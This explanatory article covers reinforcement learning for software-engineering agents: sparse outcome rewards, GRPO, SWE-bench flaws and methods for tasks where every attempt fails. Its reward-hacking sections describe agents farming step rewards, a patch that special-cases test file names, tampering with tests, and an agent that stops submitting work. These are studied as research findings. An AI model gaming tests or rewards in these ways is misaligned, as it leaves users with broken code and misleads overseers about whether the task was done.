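# Sparse rewards and reward hacking in reinforcement learning for long software engineering tasks

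## How software engineering agents are trained by reinforcement learning

A software engineering agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a real code base. It searches and edits files, runs programs and reads the results, usually over dozens of steps without human intervention. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can run a test suite on any number of attempts without a human grader.

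Reinforcement learning has two well-known difficulties here. The model usually receives a reward only once, at the end of a task, if its code passes the tests. A weak model succeeds so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from, a problem researchers call reward sparsity. Rewarding intermediate steps gives the model more to learn from, but it may then learn to collect those rewards without fixing the bug, which is one form of reward hacking.

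### One bug, from report to verdict

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. It checked each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows letters, digits and a few symbols. In Python, the dollar sign matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break, so names ending in a line break passed the check. Django's developers replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The pattern appeared in two classes, one for ASCII names and one for Unicode names, so the fix changed two lines. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the bug report and the fix.

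*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts needed to turn a bug like this into a task: an instruction, a container image, a reference patch, a second patch containing the hidden tests, two lists naming the tests that count, and a verifier, which is the program that runs those tests and reads the results. The agent gets the instruction (here, the text of the bug report) and the container, an isolated computing environment with Django's code as it stood before the repair. It does not see the hidden tests or the reference patch, which is the human developers' own fix, also called the gold patch.

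*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds such tasks automatically from pull requests, the code changes that developers submit to a project for review. The pipeline splits each accepted change into the fix and the tests that came with it, restores the code to its earlier state, and builds a container and a verifier script. It keeps the script only if the script fails on the buggy code and passes on the repaired code.

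The agent then works in turns, each consisting of one action by the agent and the environment's response. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent five tools: search, read a file, edit a file, run a shell command, and submit. In a sensible attempt at the Django bug, the agent might search for "UsernameValidator", open the file `validators.py`, change the two patterns, run a few lines of Python to confirm that a name ending in a line break now fails, and submit. The harness, or scaffold, is the software that carries commands between the model and the container. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long tasks, distinguishes the harness from the agent because the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness.

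The attempt ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of turns. The verifier then adds two kinds of hidden tests to the agent's version of the code and runs them.

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the original code and must pass after the repair. For the Django bug, such a test hands the validator a name with a trailing line break and expects a rejection.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass on the original code and must keep passing. They would confirm, for instance, that ordinary names still get through.

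The pass-to-pass tests on the second list are needed to detect fixes that break other behavior. An agent could pass the fail-to-pass test by making the validator reject every username, and only the pass-to-pass tests would catch this. According to Cui and colleagues, pass-to-pass tests typically outnumber fail-to-pass tests by ten or even a hundred to one. The task counts as solved only if every test on both lists passes, so an agent that repairs the bug but breaks one unrelated function scores the same as an agent that did nothing.

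### The vocabulary of states and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the current contents of the repository plus everything the model has read and written so far. The *action* is what the model does next, such as a search or an edit. In the notation of Cui and colleagues, the environment takes the state s_i and the action a_i and returns the next state s_(i+1). The whole sequence of states and actions, from the task description to the final state, is a *trajectory*, which many papers call a *rollout*.

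Rewards can enter this chain at two places. The *outcome reward* comes at the end and is usually 1 if the hidden tests pass and 0 if they do not. A *step reward* comes immediately after a single turn. A designer might give a small one for a command that runs without an error, or for opening a file that the real fix has to change. The simplest and most common set-up has no step rewards, so the training algorithm gets only one reward per trajectory.

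### From a verdict to a change in the model

A widely used algorithm for turning that number into learning is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*. The model attempts the same task several times. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the attempts differ. GRPO then scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

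A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, the mean and standard deviation cover all rewards in the group, and A_i is the *group-relative advantage*. A positive advantage makes the behaviour in that attempt more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude makes the change larger. Comparing each reward with the group corrects for difficulty, because a reward of 1 gives a good deal of information about what to do differently if the model usually fails the task, but none if it always solves it.

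Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Django bug and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of about 0.433. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage of every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened `validators.py`, reread it twice for no reason, changed both patterns, submitted | 1 | +1.73 |
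| 2 | Opened `validators.py`, changed only the ASCII pattern, submitted | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Opened `validators.py`, changed both patterns, then broke another function with a stray edit | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Searched the wrong directory until it ran out of turns | 0 | −0.58 |

Some implementations divide by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. Cui and colleagues use a method related to GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation and subtracts the average reward of the other three attempts from each reward, which gives +1 and −0.33. In all three versions, the success's advantage is three times the size of each failure's, and the four advantages add up to zero.

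When rewards are 0 or 1 and a share p of the group succeeds, GRPO gives each success an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). Each success therefore has an advantage of 1.73 when one attempt in four succeeds, as above, and 3.87 when one in sixteen does. This means that rare successes strongly influence the model, but if every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero.

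For each token that the model wrote, the algorithm divides the token's current probability under the model by its probability during the attempt. It multiplies this ratio by the advantage and adjusts the model's parameters to increase the product. Once the ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction favoured by the advantage, moving it further brings no additional gain, which keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much.

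The formula computes one advantage for each attempt and applies it to every turn in that attempt. In the table, the pointless rereading in attempt 1 gets +1.73, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. Every turn in attempt 3 was right until the last edit, but all of them get −0.58, including two correct changes to the patterns. Three attempts opened `validators.py`, which was the right move each time, but the algorithm encourages it in one attempt and discourages it in the other two.

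The sum for that move is still positive (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58 is about 0.58). The method works because useful turns occur more often in attempts that succeed, so over enough groups, training encourages them more than it discourages them. But this averaging takes many attempts, and more when each attempt has more turns.

In practice, each attempt takes many turns. In 9,600 trajectories from one training run, the agent of Cui and colleagues took 455,362 turns, or about 47 per trajectory. The model needed 5.6 seconds on average to write each turn, so an average attempt required more than four minutes of generation, and the whole set would have taken about 700 hours if run one after another. The final tests gave each attempt only a pass or a fail. In a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen and colleagues found that a single pass-or-fail signal provides less information about how an attempt went as tasks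 get longer, in both training and evaluation.

### The benchmarks and where they stand

Researchers test the trained agents on benchmarks that use the same format of an issue, a container and hidden tests. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, drew its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Many of the problems were unfair or unclear, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Those 500 make up SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard measure of coding ability for about a year and a half. The best models now solve nearly all of them. In a table that R&D World (2026) compiled in June from the developers' own documents, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scores 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 scores 95.0%.

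OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, partly because correct solutions often fail the tests. Its engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that gives the function any other name fails. Other tests checked for work outside the issue. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests checked the fixes for three.

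The other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems and their published fixes in training. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the fix, or exact wording from the problem statement, for at least some tasks. In one of OpenAI's examples, the Django username bug, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the issue and the corrected pattern when given only the task's identifier.

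The 59.4% figure covers only problems chosen because a model kept failing them, so it overstates the share of flawed problems in the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. Yet a model with a recent score of 95.5% fails fewer than 25 problems, so it must pass well over half of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Some of those passes may come from good guesses about unstated requirements, and others probably come from memory of the published fixes.

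In February, OpenAI advised switching to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI built from larger and more varied work. According to Scale Labs, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, and 731 of the tasks are public. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that a Pro task changes nine functions and 146 lines on average, compared with two functions and 14 lines in Verified. *One to More, More to One* (2026) classifies 87.0% of Verified tasks as bug fixes and 86.2% as changes to a single file. It classifies only 47.3% of Pro tasks as bug fixes and finds that 59.2% require changes across several modules.

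OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The same July 2026 audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. In October, Dan and colleagues released a repaired version. Twenty-three engineers had spent 404 hours on the review, and 480 of the 731 public tasks were repaired or removed. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%. Scores on a subset of 51 harder tasks still differ widely, from 52.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 98.0% for Opus 5.

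Reward design remains an unsolved problem despite scores like these, because a model has to reach them from a much lower starting point. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a score of 40.2% on Verified for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open model fine-tuned on about 5,000 successful trajectories. The flaws in the benchmarks also affect training, where tests of the same kind supply the reward. The Qwen Team points out that a test that fails correct fixes teaches the model to avoid correct behaviour, while a test that passes wrong fixes reinforces the mistake.

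### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat, because the update described above strengthens whatever behavior came before a high score, including shortcuts. The Qwen Team distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary testing errors, where a faulty patch can pass because the tests happen to miss a case that the agent also missed. In reward hacking, the agent actively exploits a loophole, for example by finding the published fix on the internet and copying it.

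It matters a great deal which reward a software agent hacks. Suppose a designer gives a step reward of 0.05 for every file the agent opens without an error, and a reward of 1 for solving the task. An agent that opens the same file 47 times collects 2.35, more than twice the reward for solving the task, without fixing the bug. Rewards for apparent progress can be exploited in a similar way. If each test that goes from failing to passing earns a bonus, and there is no penalty when a passing test starts to fail, an agent can collect the bonus repeatedly by breaking and repairing the same function. Cui and colleagues designed their step rewards with both of these tricks in mind.

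When an agent hacks the final tests, it submits a patch that the verifier accepts even though the patch doesn't solve the issue. Rajan explicitly asked a language model to write such patches. In a Django task about security settings for database connections, the model's patch applied the settings only when the certificate files had the exact names used in the test. The patch passed, but it would not have applied the settings for users whose files had other names. Rajan had shown the model the fail-to-pass tests. An agent in training does not normally see these tests, but it can cheat in other ways, including by tampering with them.

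Hacking a step reward is also easier to notice than hacking the final tests. When an agent hacks a step reward, its total step reward rises while the share of tasks that pass the final tests stalls or falls. Hacking the final tests raises that share too, so the training metrics show no problem and someone has to read the patches to find it.

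## Why a reward given only at the end teaches so little

Outcome rewards create two problems on long tasks. The model has nothing to learn from if every attempt fails, and when one succeeds, the reward doesn't show which turns contributed. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists the second problem, known as credit assignment, among three reasons why strong open software agents are hard to build. The first problem is more basic because there is no credit to assign until an attempt succeeds.

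### How often a group is informative

A group teaches the model something only if it contains both a success and a failure. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that the model makes n attempts. The chance that all of them succeed is p^n, and the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that the group is informative:

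P = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 66% chance (0.95^8) of containing only failures and almost no chance of containing only successes. That leaves a 34% chance of an informative group, one with both successes and failures. With 32 attempts, the chance rises to 81%.

| Success rate p | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 32 attempts |
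|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 56% | 81% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

The formula is symmetric, so a task with a 95% success rate is as uninformative as one with a 5% success rate. Hard tasks contribute little at the start of training, and easy tasks stop contributing once the model has mastered them.

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, rearrange the formula to choose a group size. When p is small, a group needs about ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p) attempts to have a probability P of being informative. For an 80% chance, that means 32 attempts at a success rate of 5%, 161 at 1% and 1,609 at 0.1%.

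As tasks get longer, p falls quickly. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simple chain in which the agent has to choose correctly at every step. The training run of Cui and colleagues averaged 47 turns. In a chain of that length, an agent that is right 90% of the time at each step finishes in 0.7% of attempts, and one that is right 80% of the time finishes about once in 36,000 attempts. The chain exaggerates the difficulty, because real agents can notice a mistake and undo it, but it explains how a model can be competent at most individual turns and still almost never earn a reward.

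In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in real repositories and had Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, an open coding model, make four attempts at fixing each. Of the 63 groups of attempts, 47 contained only failures, 3 contained only successes and 13 were mixed. The model could learn only from the mixed groups, about one in five.

Because tasks differ so much in difficulty, an average success rate can hide how few groups of attempts are informative. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the small model Qwen3-8B once on each of 3,200 software tasks, and it solved 342 of them. In separate runs, it solved 99.4% of those 342 tasks again but at most 0.5% of the others. If every task had the average success rate of 10.7%, about 60% of groups of eight attempts would be informative. With the measured rates, less than 5% would be.

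The proportion depends on how hard the tasks are for the model. In a less extreme case from software, *TreeFlex* (2026) describes a filter that keeps only tasks on which some earlier attempts succeeded and others failed. Of 500 tasks, 217 passed the filter for one agent and 191 for another. In tool-use training on banking tasks, *SENTINEL* (2026) reports that 57.7% of groups were mixed, 22.2% contained only failures and 20.1% contained only successes.

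### What a lone success does to the update

When a hard task does produce an informative group, the group usually contains a single success. In a group of n attempts, the share of successes p is then 1/n, so GRPO's formula √((1 − p)/p) gives the success an advantage of √(n − 1), and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). In a group of 32, the success gets +5.57 and each failure gets −0.18, so the successful attempt counts 31 times as much as any other.

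and each failure gets −1/√(n − 1). In a group of 32, that is +5.57 for the success and −0.18 for each failure, so the successful attempt counts 31 times as much as any other.

This makes the credit assignment problem worse. Every turn of the lucky attempt gets +5.57, including wrong turns that the agent later undid, and the group has no other successes to average them out. The update on a hard task therefore depends heavily on what the agent happened to do in one attempt.

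Larger groups help here too. At a success rate of 5%, about 83% of informative groups of eight contain exactly one success, compared with about 40% of those of 32. With small groups, hard tasks usually produce no update and occasionally produce a large, erratic one. Pu and colleagues suspect that this is why some earlier researchers found hard tasks harmful and removed them from training.

### Stable training that taught nothing

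*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes what happens when successes are too rare. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks, with shell commands as its only tool and a reward of 1 if the tests passed. The first run used plain GRPO and failed within 30 steps. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Almost every group of attempts consisted entirely of failures, so nearly all the updates came from the few lucky successes, and nothing in the set-up kept the model's choices varied.

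Five more versions followed. The second added a penalty for drifting from the original model and a technique called Clip-Cov, which limits the updates that reduce entropy most. This run did not collapse, but other problems appeared. The fourth version changed how the algorithm averaged over tokens and added small rewards for activity, which produced the first stable reward. The fifth used more tasks and collapsed again around step 20. The sixth started with a lower learning rate, reduced it gradually and strengthened the earlier safeguards. It remained stable until Verma stopped it at step 146.

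It had learned almost nothing by then. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and the same tasks still had the highest scores. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, so at most about 5% solved a task. The added rewards had eliminated the groups in which every attempt scored zero, but they were given for actions like running commands and producing a diff, so the updates reinforced those actions whether or not they helped repair the code.

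Verma concludes that a model of this size solves too few of these bugs for outcome rewards to work, at least with this set-up and so few tasks. But the starting success rate seems to matter more than the number of parameters. Pu and colleagues later got a large improvement from a 9-billion-parameter model, although it was a newer model that solved 31.3% of SWE-bench Verified before training. Verma's last version also limited each attempt to ten turns, while Cui and colleagues' agents averaged 47, so some attempts may have failed simply because they ran out of turns.

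### The case for more attempts

Pu and colleagues argue that researchers have blamed outcome rewards for problems caused by poor training practice. In their view, training stalls because groups of attempts are too small to contain a success, and because repeated updates on a small set of tasks make the model's behavior narrower and less stable. Their remedy, CANOPY, uses no step rewards, demonstrations or new algorithm.

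They tested it mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated applications for about 100 simulated users. Hidden tests check the final state of the applications. At each training step, the open model Qwen3-14B made 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, 2,880 in total. The reward was 1 if an attempt passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then made one update from the whole batch, discarded the attempts and collected new ones with the updated model. Training only on attempts by the model's current version is called *on-policy*.

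The design also keeps the hardest tasks in the training set and uses a small penalty to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. The algorithm gives each token equal weight, because averaging within each attempt first would reduce the influence of long attempts, including those where the agent recovered from an error.

After 90 steps, the score on the standard test set had risen from 22.8% to 79.5%. Allowing more turns at test time raised it to 83.2%. The single run submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9% on the standard set and 67.6% on a harder set that includes unfamiliar applications. The next-best trained model in the comparison scored 75.2% and 58.5% on the two sets. The untrained model solved only 58.9% of the standard set when given four tries at each task, so training did more than make the model repeat solutions it could already find in a few tries.

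Pu and colleagues then retrained the model six times, changing one part of the method each time.

| Change | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (full method) | 79.5 | |
| Partial credit for the share of tests passed | 77.7 | −1.8 |
| Averaging within each attempt first | 74.1 | −5.4 |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5 | −6.0 |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | 72.5 | −7.0 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1 | −16.4 |
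| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1 | −17.4 |

The two largest effects are hard to interpret. The run with eight attempts per task used a quarter as many attempts in total, so some of the 16.4-point effect may come from less training rather than fewer informative groups. Splitting each batch into two updates also doubled the number of updates and made each one noisier. Pu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and had the computing budget for only one run of each variant.

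Pu and colleagues' comparison of reward types supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. Partial credit didn't help when the model made 32 attempts per task, but the theory predicts that it should help most when groups of attempts are small, and no run combined it with eight attempts. Partial credit is also still an outcome reward, because it arrives at the end. They never added step rewards to their own method, so their claim that step rewards are unnecessary rests on comparisons with systems that other teams built on other models.

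Server crashes can also cause missing successes, and they turned out to matter as much as the algorithm. If a server crashes during an attempt, the training program may record a failure even though the agent did nothing wrong. After Pu and colleagues stabilized their servers and learned to exclude such attempts, runs reached 73% to 74%, while comparable earlier runs had leveled off near 47%.

### From AppWorld to software repair

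The same approach raised the open model Qwen3.5-9B from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Pu and colleagues trained it on 5,639 tasks from 1,667 repositories and excluded every repository that appears in the benchmark. They used smaller groups of 16 attempts because each attempt at a software task takes more compute. A higher turn limit at test time brought the score to 50.2%.

The 16.6-point gain is large, but the starting score was low for this model. *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) started from 42.6% with the same model. Hou and colleagues started from 53.2%, which is higher than the CANOPY model scored after training. They used a different harness, allowed 150 turns instead of 80, and let the model reason before it acted, which Pu and colleagues did not. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to work within a tight turn limit, in addition to any improvement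 at fixing bugs.

The reward in this experiment also had more than two values. An attempt that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch received −0.2, while a wrong patch received 0. Rewards can therefore differ even in a group where every attempt fails. Suppose that 12 of 16 attempts submit wrong patches and 4 submit nothing. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as it did on AppWorld, the wrong patches get an advantage of +0.58 and the others get −1.73, the same values as in a group with 12 successes and 4 failures. Because of this division, the size of the penalty makes no difference in an all-fail group, even though it is small next to a reward of 1. The update there teaches the model to submit something. Pu and colleagues ran no ablations on software, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from this penalty.

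The method also takes a lot of compute. The AppWorld run used 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 GPU-hours to train on 90 tasks. The software run used about 266,000 attempts (260 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 16 attempts per task), each up to 80 turns long.

### When the success rate is effectively zero

On AppWorld, groups with only failures disappeared within about ten steps, so the untrained model must have solved even the hard tasks often enough for 32 attempts to include a success. Many software tasks are much harder for small models. Hou and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.2% on their hardest tasks. At that rate, a group would need about 800 attempts at a task to have an 80% chance of including at least one success.

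Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a model that earned no rewards on a small puzzle. The model had to find a path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint, with ten branches of ten nodes each. Before RL training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never succeeded. They tried a variant of GRPO, two methods that score each step by how much it changes the estimated chance of success, and one that rewards the model for solving a task at least once in several tries. All four ended with a success rate of zero.

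Step-level scoring failed here because it depends on some attempts succeeding. To estimate the value of a step, these methods complete the task many times from that point. If every completion fails, the estimated chance of success is zero both before and after the step, so the step gets a score of zero. Prakash and Buvanesh tried using stronger models to produce the completions for one of the methods. This gave nonzero scores to 50% to 60% of steps, but the trained model began repeating characters and still never solved the puzzle. They suspect the stronger models behaved too differently from the one in training.

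The model eventually learned to solve the large puzzles, with no change to the algorithm, when half of the training puzzles were easier ones with five branches of five nodes. Other easy puzzles didn't help, because an easier task has to require the same skill as the hard one. With only two branches, the model learned to check two and stop, and with branches of two nodes it learned a simple lookup. *SENTINEL* reports a related difficulty with tool-use tasks, where 6 of 14 variants meant to be easier were still so hard that every attempt in the first group failed.

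Partial credit can also get training started. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) covers tasks that a model never solved in any sampled attempt. Training began with a reward for the share of test cases passed. This reward soon stopped producing improvement, with fewer than 1% of attempts passing every test. Those few successes were enough for training to continue with an all-or-nothing reward, and the model went on to solve nearly all the tasks. This role in starting training fits with the small effect that Pu and colleagues found, since their model already solved some tasks when training began.

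Software tests make partial credit less useful, though. Hou and colleagues describe a failed repair in Dask, a Python library for large datasets, that passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests for the bug. That is 99.8% of the tests, but an agent that changed nothing would have passed 99.6%. If the reward counts all tests equally, passing one of the bug's tests raises it only by the amount that breaking one existing test would lower it.

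### Help for groups in which every attempt fails

Hou and colleagues use a stronger model to repair failed attempts partway through. When all eight attempts at a task fail, their method, SPLICE, picks one at random. The stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, reads the attempt and the test results, chooses a turn to return to and writes three short new continuations from there. The model in training then tries three times to finish the task from the end of each continuation. SPLICE discards continuations that never lead to a success and trains the model to imitate the rest, giving more weight to those that lead to success more often.

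In the Dask example, writing an empty array to disk caused a division by zero. The agent's fix handled the reported case, but another function still tried to write empty blocks. The stronger model went back to turn 20, before the first edit, and proposed three alternatives. In three tries each, the first led to no successes, the second to one and the third to three. SPLICE dropped the first and gave the second a weight of 0.12 and the third a weight of 0.88.

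SPLICE addresses both problems with outcome rewards by producing a success where there was none and training the model only on the few turns that made the difference. With Qwen3-8B, plain GRPO raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.2% to 15.9%, while SPLICE raised it to 25.7%. Of the training tasks the model had initially failed, it could solve 8.1% after GRPO and 18.9% after SPLICE. With the stronger Qwen3.5-9B, the benchmark scores were 58.4% for GRPO and 61.2% for SPLICE.

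Much of the benefit comes simply from having access to a stronger model. Hou and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the model first imitates the stronger model's complete solutions and then trains with GRPO. It reached 24.4% and 59.9%, both only 1.3 points below SPLICE, and scores varied by about a point between runs. SPLICE needs less work from the stronger, more expensive model, but the model in training has to make as many as nine extra partial attempts for every failed group.

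Liang and colleagues used demonstrations to get a training signal from tasks on which every attempt by the weaker model had failed. A stronger model solved 17 of these 47 tasks at least once in four tries. After brief training on its solutions, the weaker model had both successes and failures on three of the five tasks they retested. Their full method repeats this cycle and applies GRPO only to tasks with mixed results on which the stronger model still does better. It raised the weaker model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%, while imitation alone raised it to 30.8%. On a separate benchmark of terminal tasks, the full method raised the score from 11.0% to 17.2%, but imitation alone lowered it to 9.8%.

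Another option is *distillation*, where the model learns to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token. This gives the model feedback throughout an attempt, even one that fails. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) uses distillation only on groups of attempts that all failed, because applying it everywhere made performance worse. Verma also recommends distillation after the failed SWE-bench runs but has not shown that it would have made them succeed.

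When every attempt in a group fails, Yang and colleagues rank the attempts by the share of turns that led to something the agent had not yet seen, which does not require a stronger model. If any attempt succeeds, they use the ordinary reward instead. By contrast, a method that gives step rewards only after a good outcome adds nothing when every attempt fails. Yang and colleagues' ranking improved results in a simulated household and a simulated online shop, but they found no significant evidence that the higher-ranked failures were closer to success. They did not test it on software tasks, where an agent could raise its rank by opening one irrelevant file after another.

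Some teams focus on choosing tasks. *EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) discards groups of attempts with identical rewards before each update because they are uninformative, but the model has already spent time on those attempts. Xiao and colleagues generate new tasks and favor those whose updates point in the same direction as updates from a trusted set of real tasks. This criterion is meant to exclude tasks that have mixed results but teach something irrelevant. Over three rounds, their model improved from 42.6% to 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified.

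### Tasks that stay unsolved because they are faulty

An unsolved task may be impossible to solve as written, but all of these methods treat it as merely difficult. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team grouped tasks by how often one of its models solved them, then had an AI judge explore each repository and check whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. Tasks that the model never solved were faulty far more often than tasks it usually solved. Some had instructions that were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions, and some had tests that passed only if the code reproduced the original developers' typos.

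The judge makes mistakes, particularly about whether the tests match the instructions. On that question, its best version had an F1 score of 81% against human labels (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases, and 100% is perfect). It might also wrongly label some difficult tasks as unclear, which would exaggerate the pattern. But the audits of SWE-bench Verified support the same pattern, since OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems its model kept failing.

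Making more attempts at a faulty task can do harm as well as waste computing time. If the tests reject every correct repair, an attempt can pass only by guessing an unstated requirement or exploiting the tests. If just one attempt in a group of 32 passed this way, each of its turns would get the full advantage of +5.57. Help from a stronger model carries a similar risk when that model has access to the test results, as it does in SPLICE, because it can steer the repair toward whatever passes the tests.

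Removing faulty tasks before training reduces this risk. A model the Qwen Team trained on the filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench than a model trained without the filter, and the two did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

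## How rule-based step rewards lead an agent to stop finishing its task

Step rewards are another way to train an agent that rarely succeeds, because attempts at the same task can earn different rewards even when none of them fixes the bug. The simplest step rewards come from fixed rules that a program can check immediately. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) call such rules stepwise critics in *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*. They trained a software agent with these rules, and after 100 updates it had almost stopped submitting its work.

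### The experiment

Sun and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They built containers for 457 real GitHub issues and had a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, attempt each one eight times. They first trained the small model to imitate about 3,000 of these attempts, many of which probably failed, since DeepSeek-V3 solves only 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified in this set-up. They then trained it on the same 457 tasks using reinforcement learning with GRPO. An attempt could last at most 15 turns.

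The agent had four tools: a shell, a file editor, a web search and a submit command. The rewards were as follows.

| When | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| End of the attempt | The agent never submitted | −2 |
| | It submitted without changing any code | −1 |
| | It submitted a patch that fails the tests | 0 |
| | It submitted a patch that passes the tests | 10 |
| Every turn | The output has the required format | 0.1 |
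| | The tool call runs successfully | 0.1 |
| | The agent chose the shell, editor or submit tool | 0.2 |
| | The agent chose the web search | 0.1 |

A turn without mistakes therefore earns 0.4, or 0.3 if the agent searches the web. These rules make sense because a model that can't call its tools correctly can't repair anything. Even DeepSeek-V3 makes such mistakes. In an example from Sun and colleagues, it tries to open a file on its second turn without giving line numbers, and the editor returns an error.

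But the rules don't measure progress on the bug. An edit that repairs the code earns 0.4, and so does a search the agent has already run three times.

### What different attempts earn

The simplest way to combine these rewards is to add them up, which Sun and colleagues call direct accumulation. They don't specify exactly how they total the step rewards over an attempt, so the figures below assume a plain sum. An average over turns would be hard to reconcile with what happened in training, because it could never exceed 0.4, too little to outweigh the penalty of 2 for not submitting.

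| Attempt | Step rewards | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits a failing patch on turn 5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Searches the code for 15 turns and never submits | 6.0 | −2 | 4.0 |
| Searches for 14 turns, then submits without having changed anything | 6.0 | −1 | 5.0 |
| Searches for 13 turns, makes one wrong edit, then submits | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Submits a correct patch on turn 5 | 2.0 | 10 | 12.0 |

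The submit command ends the attempt, so the agent earns no step rewards after it. An agent that submits a failing patch on turn 5 avoids the penalty of 2 but gives up 0.4 on each of the ten remaining turns, or 4.0 in total. It would have earned more by searching until the turns ran out.

Submitting early increases the average reward only if the patch has a good enough chance of being right. If that chance is p, submitting on turn 5 gives an average of 2.0 + 10p, which exceeds 4.0 only when p is above 20%. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Its success rate on the training tasks may have been higher, because it had already imitated attempts at them, but it was very unlikely to be near 20%.

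The required chance falls as the attempt goes on, reaching 8% on turn 8 and zero on turn 10. From turn 11 onward, even a patch that is certain to fail earns more than no patch.

### What happened in training

Sun and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified every 25 updates. They measured the completion rate (the share of attempts that end in a submission), the modification rate (the share that change the code before submitting) and the resolution rate (the share that solve the task).

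| Updates | Completion | Modification | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 19.6% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 19.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| 50 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| 75 | 9.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On a second benchmark, a sample of 50 crashes in the Linux kernel, the completion rate fell from 22.0% to zero. Total reward kept rising during training because the step rewards grew by more than the outcome reward fell.

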